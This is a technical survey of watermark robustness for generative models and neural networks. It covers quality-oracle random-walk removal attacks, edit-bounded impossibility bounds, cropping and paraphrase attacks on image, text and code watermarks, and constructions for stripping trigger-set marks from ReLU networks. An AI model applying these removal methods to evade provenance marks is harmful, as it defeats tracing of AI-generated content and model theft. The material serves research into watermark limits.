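The attacker has two oracles. The *quality oracle* returns $Q(x,y)$ for any response. The *perturbation oracle* makes a random change to a response, and the result is at least as good with probability $\epsilon_{\text{pert}}$ or more. This probability can be small, but not close to zero.

Suppose the attacker keeps making random changes to a marked essay and rejects any that would make it worse than the original. The essay then moves randomly among the good responses to the prompt. After enough changes, it no longer depends on the starting point, as if someone who had never seen the marked essay had picked a good response at random. A sound detector almost always outputs "not marked" on such a response.

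A secret key doesn't help the owner against this attack, because the attacker makes random changes that don't depend on the key and never tries to learn where the mark is. The attacker also doesn't need a detection oracle, unlike attackers who search the neighbourhood of a marked object.

The theorem needs a *mixing condition* on the network of good responses, in which one response links to another if a single random change can lead from the first to the second. The network must be irreducible, meaning that the attacker can get from any good response to any other without passing through a bad one. It must also be aperiodic, which rules out walks that alternate forever between two groups of responses. These conditions guarantee that the walk eventually forgets its starting point. The time this takes is at most a constant times

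$$\frac{1}{1-g}\,\log\frac{1}{\pi_{\min}\,\epsilon_{\text{dist}}},$$

where $\epsilon_{\text{dist}}$ is the remaining dependence on the starting point, $\pi_{\min}$ is the long-run probability of the rarest response, and $g$ is the second-largest eigenvalue, in absolute value, of the matrix of transition probabilities.

If all 200-token texts from OPT's vocabulary of 50,272 are equally likely, $\log(1/\pi_{\min})$ is only about 2,200, so the huge number of possible texts is not the problem. The first factor could be far larger. If parts of the network have few links between them, $g$ is very close to 1 and the walk may take impractically long. Nobody can compute $g$ for a network of this size.

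When the mixing condition holds for marked responses of at least median quality, the stated success probability is about $(1-\epsilon_{\text{pos}})/2$, where $\epsilon_{\text{pos}}$ is the false-alarm rate. With a false-alarm rate of 10%, this is about 45%, and it rises to about 90% if the condition holds for almost all marked responses.

Some prompts, such as a set of equations with one solution, have too few good responses for an attacker to make random changes without lowering quality. Zhang and colleagues point out that the owner can't watermark responses to these prompts either, because watermarking also requires many good responses to choose from.

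The proof has a gap because the final essay can depend on the key. The attacker rejects anything worse than the marked essay, so the outcome depends on that essay's quality, which the owner can use the key to set. Suppose there are 20 grades of quality, each vastly rarer than the one below. The key is a random grade, the marked model always writes essays of that grade, and the detector flags exactly those essays, so the false-alarm rate is 5%. A random essay that is at least as good as the marked one almost always has the same grade, so the detector still flags it.

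With $m$ possible grades, the mark survives with probability at most about $m\,\epsilon_{\text{pos}}$, so this counterexample needs a false-alarm rate that is not small compared with $1/m$. With ten grades and a false-alarm rate of one in a million, the bound is about one in 100,000, and the gap makes no practical difference.

The same reasoning would apply to a model's weights if the attacker could measure the quality of candidate models, which Christ and colleagues' attacker cannot do, and if random changes to the weights mixed quickly. The second condition may be hard to meet, because the attacker would end up with a random good model, and finding a good model normally takes a full training run.

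### A limit on changes instead of quality

*The Coding Limits of Robust Watermarking for Generative Models* (Francati, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) replaces the condition on quality with a limit on the number of changes. An output is a string of $n$ symbols from an alphabet of size $q$, and the attacker may change at most a fraction $\alpha$ of them. The detector must still return "marked", except with negligible probability.

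They prove that no sound scheme can meet this definition if $\alpha$ is above

$$1-\frac1q$$

by any fixed margin. For bits, the threshold is one half. The attacker replaces every symbol with a random one. On average, a fraction $1/q$ of the symbols happen to stay the same, so the attacker stays within the limit. But the result is a random string that has nothing to do with the key. Soundness requires the detector to output "not marked" on it, and robustness requires "marked".

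This needs no quality oracle, no mixing condition and no assumption about computing power. It also holds for very unreliable detectors. If a detector may wrongly flag any given string half the time, it will miss about half of the marked strings after this attack.

Below the threshold, a simple scheme works. The key is a random string, the marked output is the same string, and the detector flags everything close enough to it. If the string has 10,000 bits and the detector allows up to 45% of them to differ, it flags a given innocent string with probability below one in $10^{22}$. This scheme can't be used in a real generator because every output would be identical. But the pseudorandom codes that Christ and Gunn proposed in 2024 produce a fresh string each time and tolerate independent errors in any fixed share of bits below one half. Alrabiah and colleagues' limit of one quarter applies to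 an attacker who can choose which bits to change and can query the decoder.

The threshold depends on what counts as a symbol. If the symbols are OPT's tokens, the threshold is 99.998%, so the theorem applies only to attackers who replace almost all of the text. The theorem is much more informative about marks hidden in bits.

*Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* applies the limit to only part of the attacker's text. The text must contain a passage of a set length that is close to a marked response, but the rest can be anything. This covers a student who copies a marked paragraph into their own essay.

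### The two definitions on one sentence

Suppose the prompt asks for a one-sentence story about a lost dog, and the marked response is "A grey terrier waited by the station until midnight came." One attacker may change at most 30% of the words, position by position, while the other may submit any story that is at least as good.

| Submitted sentence | Words changed | Allowed under the 30% limit? | Allowed under the quality condition? |
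|---|---|---|---|
| A brown terrier waited by the station until midnight came. | 10% | Yes | Yes |
| A grey terrier waited by the station until purple came. | 10% | Yes | No |
| Three children found the missing spaniel asleep inside a church. | 100% | No | Yes |

Neither definition is stricter in every case. The edit-bounded definition requires the detector to flag the nonsense about purple, even though it would be useless to a thief. The quality-bounded definition requires the detector to flag the story about the spaniel if the attacker can produce it, and soundness means the detector can't do this by flagging every good story about a lost dog.

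*On the Information-Theoretic Limits of Latent-Space Watermarking Through Pretrained Generators* (2026) uses another condition. The attacker runs the generator again on the same content, and the new output must follow the probability distribution the generator should have for that content. This also prevents the attacker from winning with a ruined image, but it doesn't require the new image to be close to the old one.

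### Cropping an image

Francati and colleagues tested a watermark by Gunn, Zhao and Song for the image generator Stable Diffusion. The watermark is a pseudorandom codeword hidden in the signs of the generator's 16,384 random starting numbers. To detect it, the owner estimates these numbers from the finished image. About 10% of the estimated signs are wrong even if nobody has edited the image.

Noise, blur and colour adjustments raised the error rate to at most 26%, and heavy JPEG compression raised it to 32%. The owner could still detect the mark in all these cases. Cropping a narrow border and enlarging the image to its original size left it looking almost the same, but produced error rates near 50% in more than a thousand images, and the decoder failed every time.

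This edit lets a quality-bounded attacker win, but it changes too many of the hidden signs for an edit-bounded attacker with a limit of 45%. The number of changed signs is therefore a poor measure of how much a viewer would notice.

The test is weaker evidence than it appears for Francati and colleagues' claim that their theoretical limit matters in practice. In the one image for which they give an exact figure, the crop flipped 48.07% of the signs. The number of signs that still matched is 4.9 standard deviations above chance, so an owner who had kept the codeword could still recognise the image. The decoder failed because it has to reconstruct the codeword from the damaged signs, which is harder.

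The theorem also assumes that the attacker changes each symbol independently, but cropping and resizing move the whole image in a regular way. *What Limits Robustness in Deep Image Watermarking* (2026) describes recovery after such edits as a problem of alignment, not signal strength. If the owner can work out how the image was cropped and reverse it, they may recover many of the signs. But when *What Breaks Local Watermarks?* (2026) tested a realignment method called SyncSeal, the method helped mainly with the kinds of whole-image changes it was built for, and in several cases it made another scheme's mark harder to read.

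### Imperfect judges and slow mixing

Zhang and colleagues tested their theorem's assumptions by attacking three text watermarks on Llama-2-7B, using small open models to alter the text. The attack lowered the average detection scores from between 3.5 and 8.2 standard deviations above normal to between 0.7 and 1.6. These averages are below the usual threshold of 1.645, but many individual texts could still have scored above it. GPT-4, which took no part in the attack, slightly preferred the original texts, with average scores between −0.07 and −0.09 on a scale from −1 to 1. Those scores cover only texts from which the attack had removed the watermark.

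The small model could not have written the texts alone. GPT-4 strongly preferred the marked text to the small model's own writing in all 40 comparisons.

Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025), in *Sandcastles in the Storm*, tested both assumptions more thoroughly. To check mixing, they took two responses to the same prompt, changed one up to 1,000 times, and asked language models which original the altered text had come from. If mixing had been complete, the models could only have guessed. They chose correctly in all 4,555 tests, although the hardest cases needed a stronger model.

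These walks were nowhere near mixed, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. The marks may still have been removed, because mixing is sufficient for removal but not necessary. If somebody retells a story in new words, for example, a reader can still recognise the plot, but a mark in the choice of words may be gone.

The quality judges also made many mistakes. Harel-Canada and colleagues compared their verdicts with 795 human judgments. The best judge, GPT-4o fine-tuned for the task, had an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 77.4%. People judged about a quarter of the texts it approved to be worse than the originals.

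Across three watermarks and seven kinds of random change, the attacks removed the mark 26% of the time on average. Human reviewers judged only about 40% of the successfully attacked texts they saw to be at least as good as the originals, which reduces the average success rate to about 10%.

But an attacker would use the best method. After human review, the best kind of change succeeded 18% of the time against one watermark, 23% against another and 49% against the third, though the last figure is based on only 20 reviewed texts. These rates are inconveniently low for a student who needs one unwatermarked essay quickly, but far too high for a strong watermark.

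Harel-Canada and colleagues also doubt that the network of good responses is irreducible. Turning *Star Wars* into *The Lord of the Rings* through small edits would probably produce muddled stories along the way. If the judge rejects those stories, the attacker can't get from one plot to the other. Allowing temporary drops in quality, or larger edits, might solve this.

Zhang and colleagues expected better models to make both assumptions easier to meet. *Watermarking in the Sand*, a blog post about the paper by Edelman, Zhang and Barak (2023), adds that these improvements help the attacker more than the owner. A judge only has to answer yes or no, which leaves almost no room for a watermark, so the attacker can even use the watermarked model as the judge. Harel-Canada and colleagues tested models from 2025 or earlier and accept that better judges could make the attack viable.

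A more accurate judge could also make mixing slower, because it would reject more of the muddled texts between two good ones. The attacker would then need a model that can make large changes without losing quality. As freely available models get better at this, they also get closer to writing the whole text unaided, at which point the attacker no longer needs the watermarked model.

For program code, the attacker can run tests instead of asking a judge. In *Disappearing Ink*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) found that the detectors for three watermarks did little better than random guessing after ordinary tools had rewritten the code without changing its behaviour. For prose, Falahati and Golab prove in *Fragile by Design* that no watermark can be both robust and imperceptible if the attacker has an ideal paraphraser. They also report that imperfect paraphrasers easily break robustness.

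## Exact agreement on a specified set of inputs

Wurm asks whether a stripped network exists at all. The stripped network must give exactly the same outputs as the marked one on a region of ordinary inputs, so no judge of quality is needed.

An instance of the problem has four parts:

- a marked network $N$;
- a region $A$ of ordinary inputs, described by linear inequalities such as "this reading is at most 1";
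- keys $k_1,\dots,k_r$, which are inputs outside $A$, together with the outputs $y_i=N(k_i)$ that the owner expects;
- a size limit $s$.

The answer is yes if there is a network $N'$ with at most $s$ nodes such that

$$N'(x)=N(x)\ \text{ for all } x\in A, \qquad\text{and}\qquad N'(k_i)\neq y_i\ \text{ for at least one } i.$$

The keys are a trigger set, and a "no" answer means that nobody can remove the mark within the size limit. All units in the networks below, including the output units, are rectifiers, which output $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)=\max(0,z)$. Each unit takes its inputs only from the previous layer.

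### The class Σ₂ᵖ

Deciding whether two given networks agree on $A$ is in co-NP, which means that every "no" answer has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. A proof that the networks differ specifies which rectifiers are on in each network and which output differs. With the rectifiers fixed, both networks are linear, so linear programming can determine in polynomial time whether $A$ contains an input that produces this on-off pattern and makes that output differ.

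If the networks have one hidden layer, a polynomial-time algorithm can even test whether they agree on all inputs. For any fixed number of hidden layers that is two or more, the problem is co-NP-complete, according to *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (2025).

The class Σ₂ᵖ contains problems of the form "there is a short $w$ such that, for every short $z$, a quick test succeeds". It includes all of NP and co-NP, and most researchers believe that it is larger than both. The watermark problem has this form, with $N'$ as $w$ and the possible disagreements as $z$. Wurm's proposition shows that the problem is in Σ₂ᵖ by guessing $N'$, using a co-NP oracle to check whether it agrees with $N$ on $A$, and running it on the keys. Wurm used the same method in *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (2024) to determine whether a smaller network computes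 the same function.

The proposition assumes that the weights of $N'$ are fractions with only polynomially many digits. The limit $s$ counts only nodes, so without this assumption even a small $N'$ could have weights too long to guess. Perhaps a thief never needs such weights, but Wurm lists this as an open problem. The linear programming argument doesn't help, because a network multiplies the weights along each path, which makes the conditions on unknown weights nonlinear.

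### A size limit that is too generous

Suppose a network takes two sensor readings, each normally between 0 and 1. It has three hidden layers of ten units each and two outputs, which makes 34 nodes including the inputs. The owner's key is the input $(1.5,\,0.5)$.

The region has four inequalities, and the thief adds one unit for each to the first hidden layer. Their sum is

$$v(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_1)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-1)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_2)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-1).$$

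This sum is zero everywhere in the region and positive outside it, with a value of 0.5 at the key. One extra unit in each later layer carries the sum forward.

The thief can't add $v$ to the existing output units, because a unit that receives $-3$ outputs 0 and still outputs 0 after the thief adds 0.5. Instead, the thief keeps the old outputs as a fourth hidden layer and puts two new output units after them, each of which adds $v$ to one old output. The old outputs and $v$ are never negative, so the new rectifiers leave the sums unchanged. The new network computes $N(x)+v(x)$, which equals $N(x)$ on the region and differs from it everywhere else.

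This takes four units for the inequalities, three to carry the sum and two new outputs, for a total of 43 nodes. In general, if $N$ has $T$ nodes, $h$ hidden layers and $o$ outputs, and the region has $m$ inequalities, then the answer is always yes for

$$s\ \ge\ T+m+h+o.$$

How the owner embedded the mark makes no difference.

A smaller limit is enough if the thief knows a key. A key outside the region violates at least one inequality, so the thief needs only one unit, for that inequality. The thief can also avoid the new outputs by multiplying the unit's value by a large enough factor. At the key above, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-1)$ is 0.5, and a factor of 7 raises the $-3$ to $0.5$. This adds one unit per hidden layer, for a total of 37 nodes. For any network with at least one hidden layer, the question is therefore nontrivial only when $s<T+h$.

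The same bound fills a small gap in the proof of the proposition. Even if $s$ has only a few hundred digits, its value can be so large that $N'$ might be too large to guess. Since the answer is yes for every $s \geq T+h$, the algorithm can replace any larger $s$ with $T+h$.

### When the answer is no

The answer can be no just below this bound, for example for a network with one input, one hidden unit and one output that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$. The region is the interval from 0 to 1, where the output equals the input. The key is $-1$, with expected output 0. Here $T+h=4$, and four nodes are enough to change the output at the key.

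Three nodes are not enough. A network with at most three nodes has at most one hidden unit, and the network must output $x$ throughout the region. Below 0, the output unit's input either continues to equal $x$ or stops changing at some point because the hidden unit switches off. Either way, this input is never positive, so the network outputs 0 at $-1$.

The mark is irremovable at $s=3$, but it is not evidence of ownership, because every three-node network that gives the right outputs in the region passes the test, including one a competitor built independently. The problem has no soundness condition, so the answer can be "no" simply because the owner chose keys whose outputs follow from ordinary behaviour.

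The answer can also be "no" because $s$ is too small for any network to match $N$ on the region. If the owner's marking procedure doesn't change the network's outputs in the region, and the unmarked original fails a key, then the original is itself a stripped network, and the answer is "yes" whenever $s$ is at least the original's size. This doesn't apply to a mark like Adi and colleagues', because training on triggers also shifts the network's numerical outputs on ordinary photographs.

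### How hard is the problem?

The proposition gives only an upper bound, so it would still be true if somebody found a fast algorithm for the watermark problem. Wurm conjectures that the problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete and hopes to prove this by adapting a theorem by Umans about shortening logical formulas written as an OR of ANDs.

A co-NP lower bound is easier to prove. Wurm turns a logical formula in a standard form into a network $g$ with values between 0 and 1. If the formula is unsatisfiable, $g$ is 0 everywhere, and otherwise it takes both values 0 and 1. The marked network has an additional input $t$ and outputs $g(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(t)$. The region is $t\le 0$. The key has $t=1$ and every other input equal to ½, where $g$ is 0, so the owner expects the output 1. The value of $s$ leaves room for the inputs and one output unit but no hidden units.

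If the formula is unsatisfiable, a network that always outputs 0 agrees on the region and fails the key, so the answer is yes. If it is satisfiable, $N'$ would have to vary between 0 and 1 without exceeding 1. A single rectifier can't do this, because it is either constant or grows without limit, so the answer is no. The watermark problem is therefore at least as hard as recognising unsatisfiable formulas, which is co-NP-complete.

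Results on similar problems make the conjecture plausible. One such problem is deciding whether a given logical formula has an equivalent with at most $k$ occurrences of variables. Buchfuhrer and Umans proved in 2008 that this problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete under a loose notion of reduction. *Propositional formula minimization is $\Sigma_2^p$-complete under many-one reductions* (Jaakkola, 2026) proves the same under the standard notion, which had been an open question since at least 1979. An AI model, GPT-Sol-6.1, found the 2026 proof.

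*The Complexity of ReLU Network Synthesis from a Parameter Multiset* (Myrisiotis, 2026) studies neural networks whose weights must all come from a given multiset of numbers. Deciding whether such a network can match a target network to within 1 everywhere on a box is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, even if it may have only one unit. Exact agreement on all real inputs is easier to decide when the number of units is fixed, because a polynomial number of test inputs then separates all candidates that compute different functions. The problem therefore reduces to one NP condition and one co-NP condition. If the number of units can grow, the complexity of deciding exact agreement is open here too. Neither result settles the watermark problem, because a thief can choose any weights.

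### What an equivalence checker can prove

Some programs, such as VeryDiff from *Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024), compare two networks over a region of inputs. Suppose an owner receives a candidate $N'$ that fails verification with a key. If the program finds an input in $A$ on which $N'$ and $N$ differ, $N'$ doesn't count as a stripped network. If it proves that they agree on all of $A$, the mark is removable.

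Checking candidates one at a time can't prove that the mark is unremovable, though. A network with only 100 weights of 8 bits each has $2^{800}$, or about $10^{241}$, possible settings, so refuting a million of them leaves nearly all untested.

If Wurm's conjecture is right and a widely held belief about these complexity classes holds, no method, even one that rules out many candidates at once, can solve every instance with polynomially many calls to a checker. Wurm proves the corresponding result for a related problem, deciding whether a network has a backdoor trigger made from a finite set of pixel values. For watermarks, the result depends on the conjecture. Wurm's statement that claims of provenance rest on a "$\Sigma_2^P$ assumption" is therefore stronger than the proposition.

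Requiring exact agreement also excludes most practical attacks. Teuber and colleagues note that pruning always changes a network's behaviour, so it is typically impossible to prove that two classifiers give the same label on large parts of the input space. If a thief pruned a stolen network and this changed one answer in a million, the attack would fail under Wurm's definition, even though no customer would notice the change.

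The problem stays in Σ₂ᵖ if the condition is relaxed to require only that outputs differ by less than $\varepsilon$, or that the labels are the same. Checking either condition is still in co-NP, so the proof of the proposition still works. Requiring agreement on 99.99% of the region is different, because it involves measuring the fraction of the region where the outputs disagree. Wurm leaves such counting versions open.

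### One failed key or a failed verification

In Wurm's problem, a key fails if the output changes by any amount. The 43-node network above therefore fails every key. But it adds the same number to both outputs, so the larger output stays larger and the label doesn't change. An owner who checks only labels would still recognise the network.

The thief can change the labels by multiplying the sum by a large factor and adding the result to just one output. If the factor is large enough for the keys closest to the region, all keys then get the same label. With 100 keys labeled at random from ten classes, only about ten labels would still match, so the network would fail Adi and colleagues' test.

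A single failed key would not be enough to evade that test, which tolerates seven failures on CIFAR-10. The answer to Wurm's problem can therefore be "yes" because of a network that the owner's detector still flags. The condition is easy to change to "at least eight keys get the wrong label", and the problem stays in Σ₂ᵖ because the algorithm already runs $N'$ on every key and can count the failures.

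### Keys inside the region

If every key is inside $A$, the answer is no for every $s$, however weak the mark, as in the toy example where the closeness condition covered the trigger pictures. If the keys are outside $A$, the answer is yes for every $s$ of at least $T+h$. Wurm requires keys to be outside $A$ because owners deliberately choose keys that don't resemble ordinary inputs.

The choice of region therefore matters. An obvious choice for photographs, letting every pixel value vary between 0 and 1, includes every possible picture and so includes abstract trigger images. A narrower region must still contain all ordinary photographs and, because it is defined by linear inequalities, every blend of two photographs. Nobody has a short list of inequalities that does this and excludes the triggers.

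Teuber and colleagues propose a condition that requires the same label only on inputs where the reference network is confident. If the marked copy is the reference, this condition could cover the triggers again, since a network that has learned its triggers well may be very confident about them.

### Existence and search

If enough nodes are allowed, finding a stripped network is as easy as proving that one exists, because the thief can write down the 43-node network from the marked network and the four inequalities without knowing any keys. To write down the 37-node version, the thief must also know or guess which inequality a key violates.

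If the network's size is more tightly limited, a network without the watermark, such as the owner's original, may exist without the thief being able to find it. Searching for small networks is hard in general. *NP-Hardness of Minimizing Neurons in Two-Hidden-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) shows that it is NP-hard to find the smallest number of hidden units with which a two-hidden-layer ReLU network can approximate a given one, even if the weights may be any real numbers.

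This is worst-case hardness, so it doesn't protect any particular watermark. A Σ₂ᵖ-complete problem can have many easy instances, and an owner needs removal to be hard for a randomly drawn key and a network that somebody actually trained. A fast algorithm for Wurm's problem also wouldn't necessarily help a thief, because it takes the keys as input and the thief doesn't know them.

### Attackers who only adjust the weights

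A thief who fine-tunes a stolen network makes small changes to its weights but keeps its architecture. The thief therefore cannot add units, and the unknowns are now the weights themselves. In a chain of two units with weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ that outputs $x$ on the region from 0 to 1, exact agreement requires $w_1w_2=1$ if the biases stay at zero. This equation multiplies two unknowns, and deeper networks multiply more.

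Wurm shows how much such products can matter in a related problem, deciding whether some small error in the weights, together with some permitted input, can produce a forbidden output. For networks whose units have no rectifier and just pass on weighted sums, the usual verification questions take only polynomial time when the weights are fixed. Allowing errors in the weights makes the problem as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations has a real solution. This remains true for very small errors, although the proof needs some weights to appear on two connections, as they do in the convolutional layers of image classifiers.

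The watermark version would also require agreement on every input in $A$. Wurm's problem of repairing a faulty network has the same form. The repair problem is in Σ₂ᵖ if the changed weights come from a finite grid, such as numbers stored in a fixed number of bits. If the weights can vary continuously, Wurm shows only that the problem is in a class defined by polynomial conditions on real numbers. Wurm calls attackers who make small changes to the weights "the more realistic threat model", but doesn't classify the watermark problem for them.
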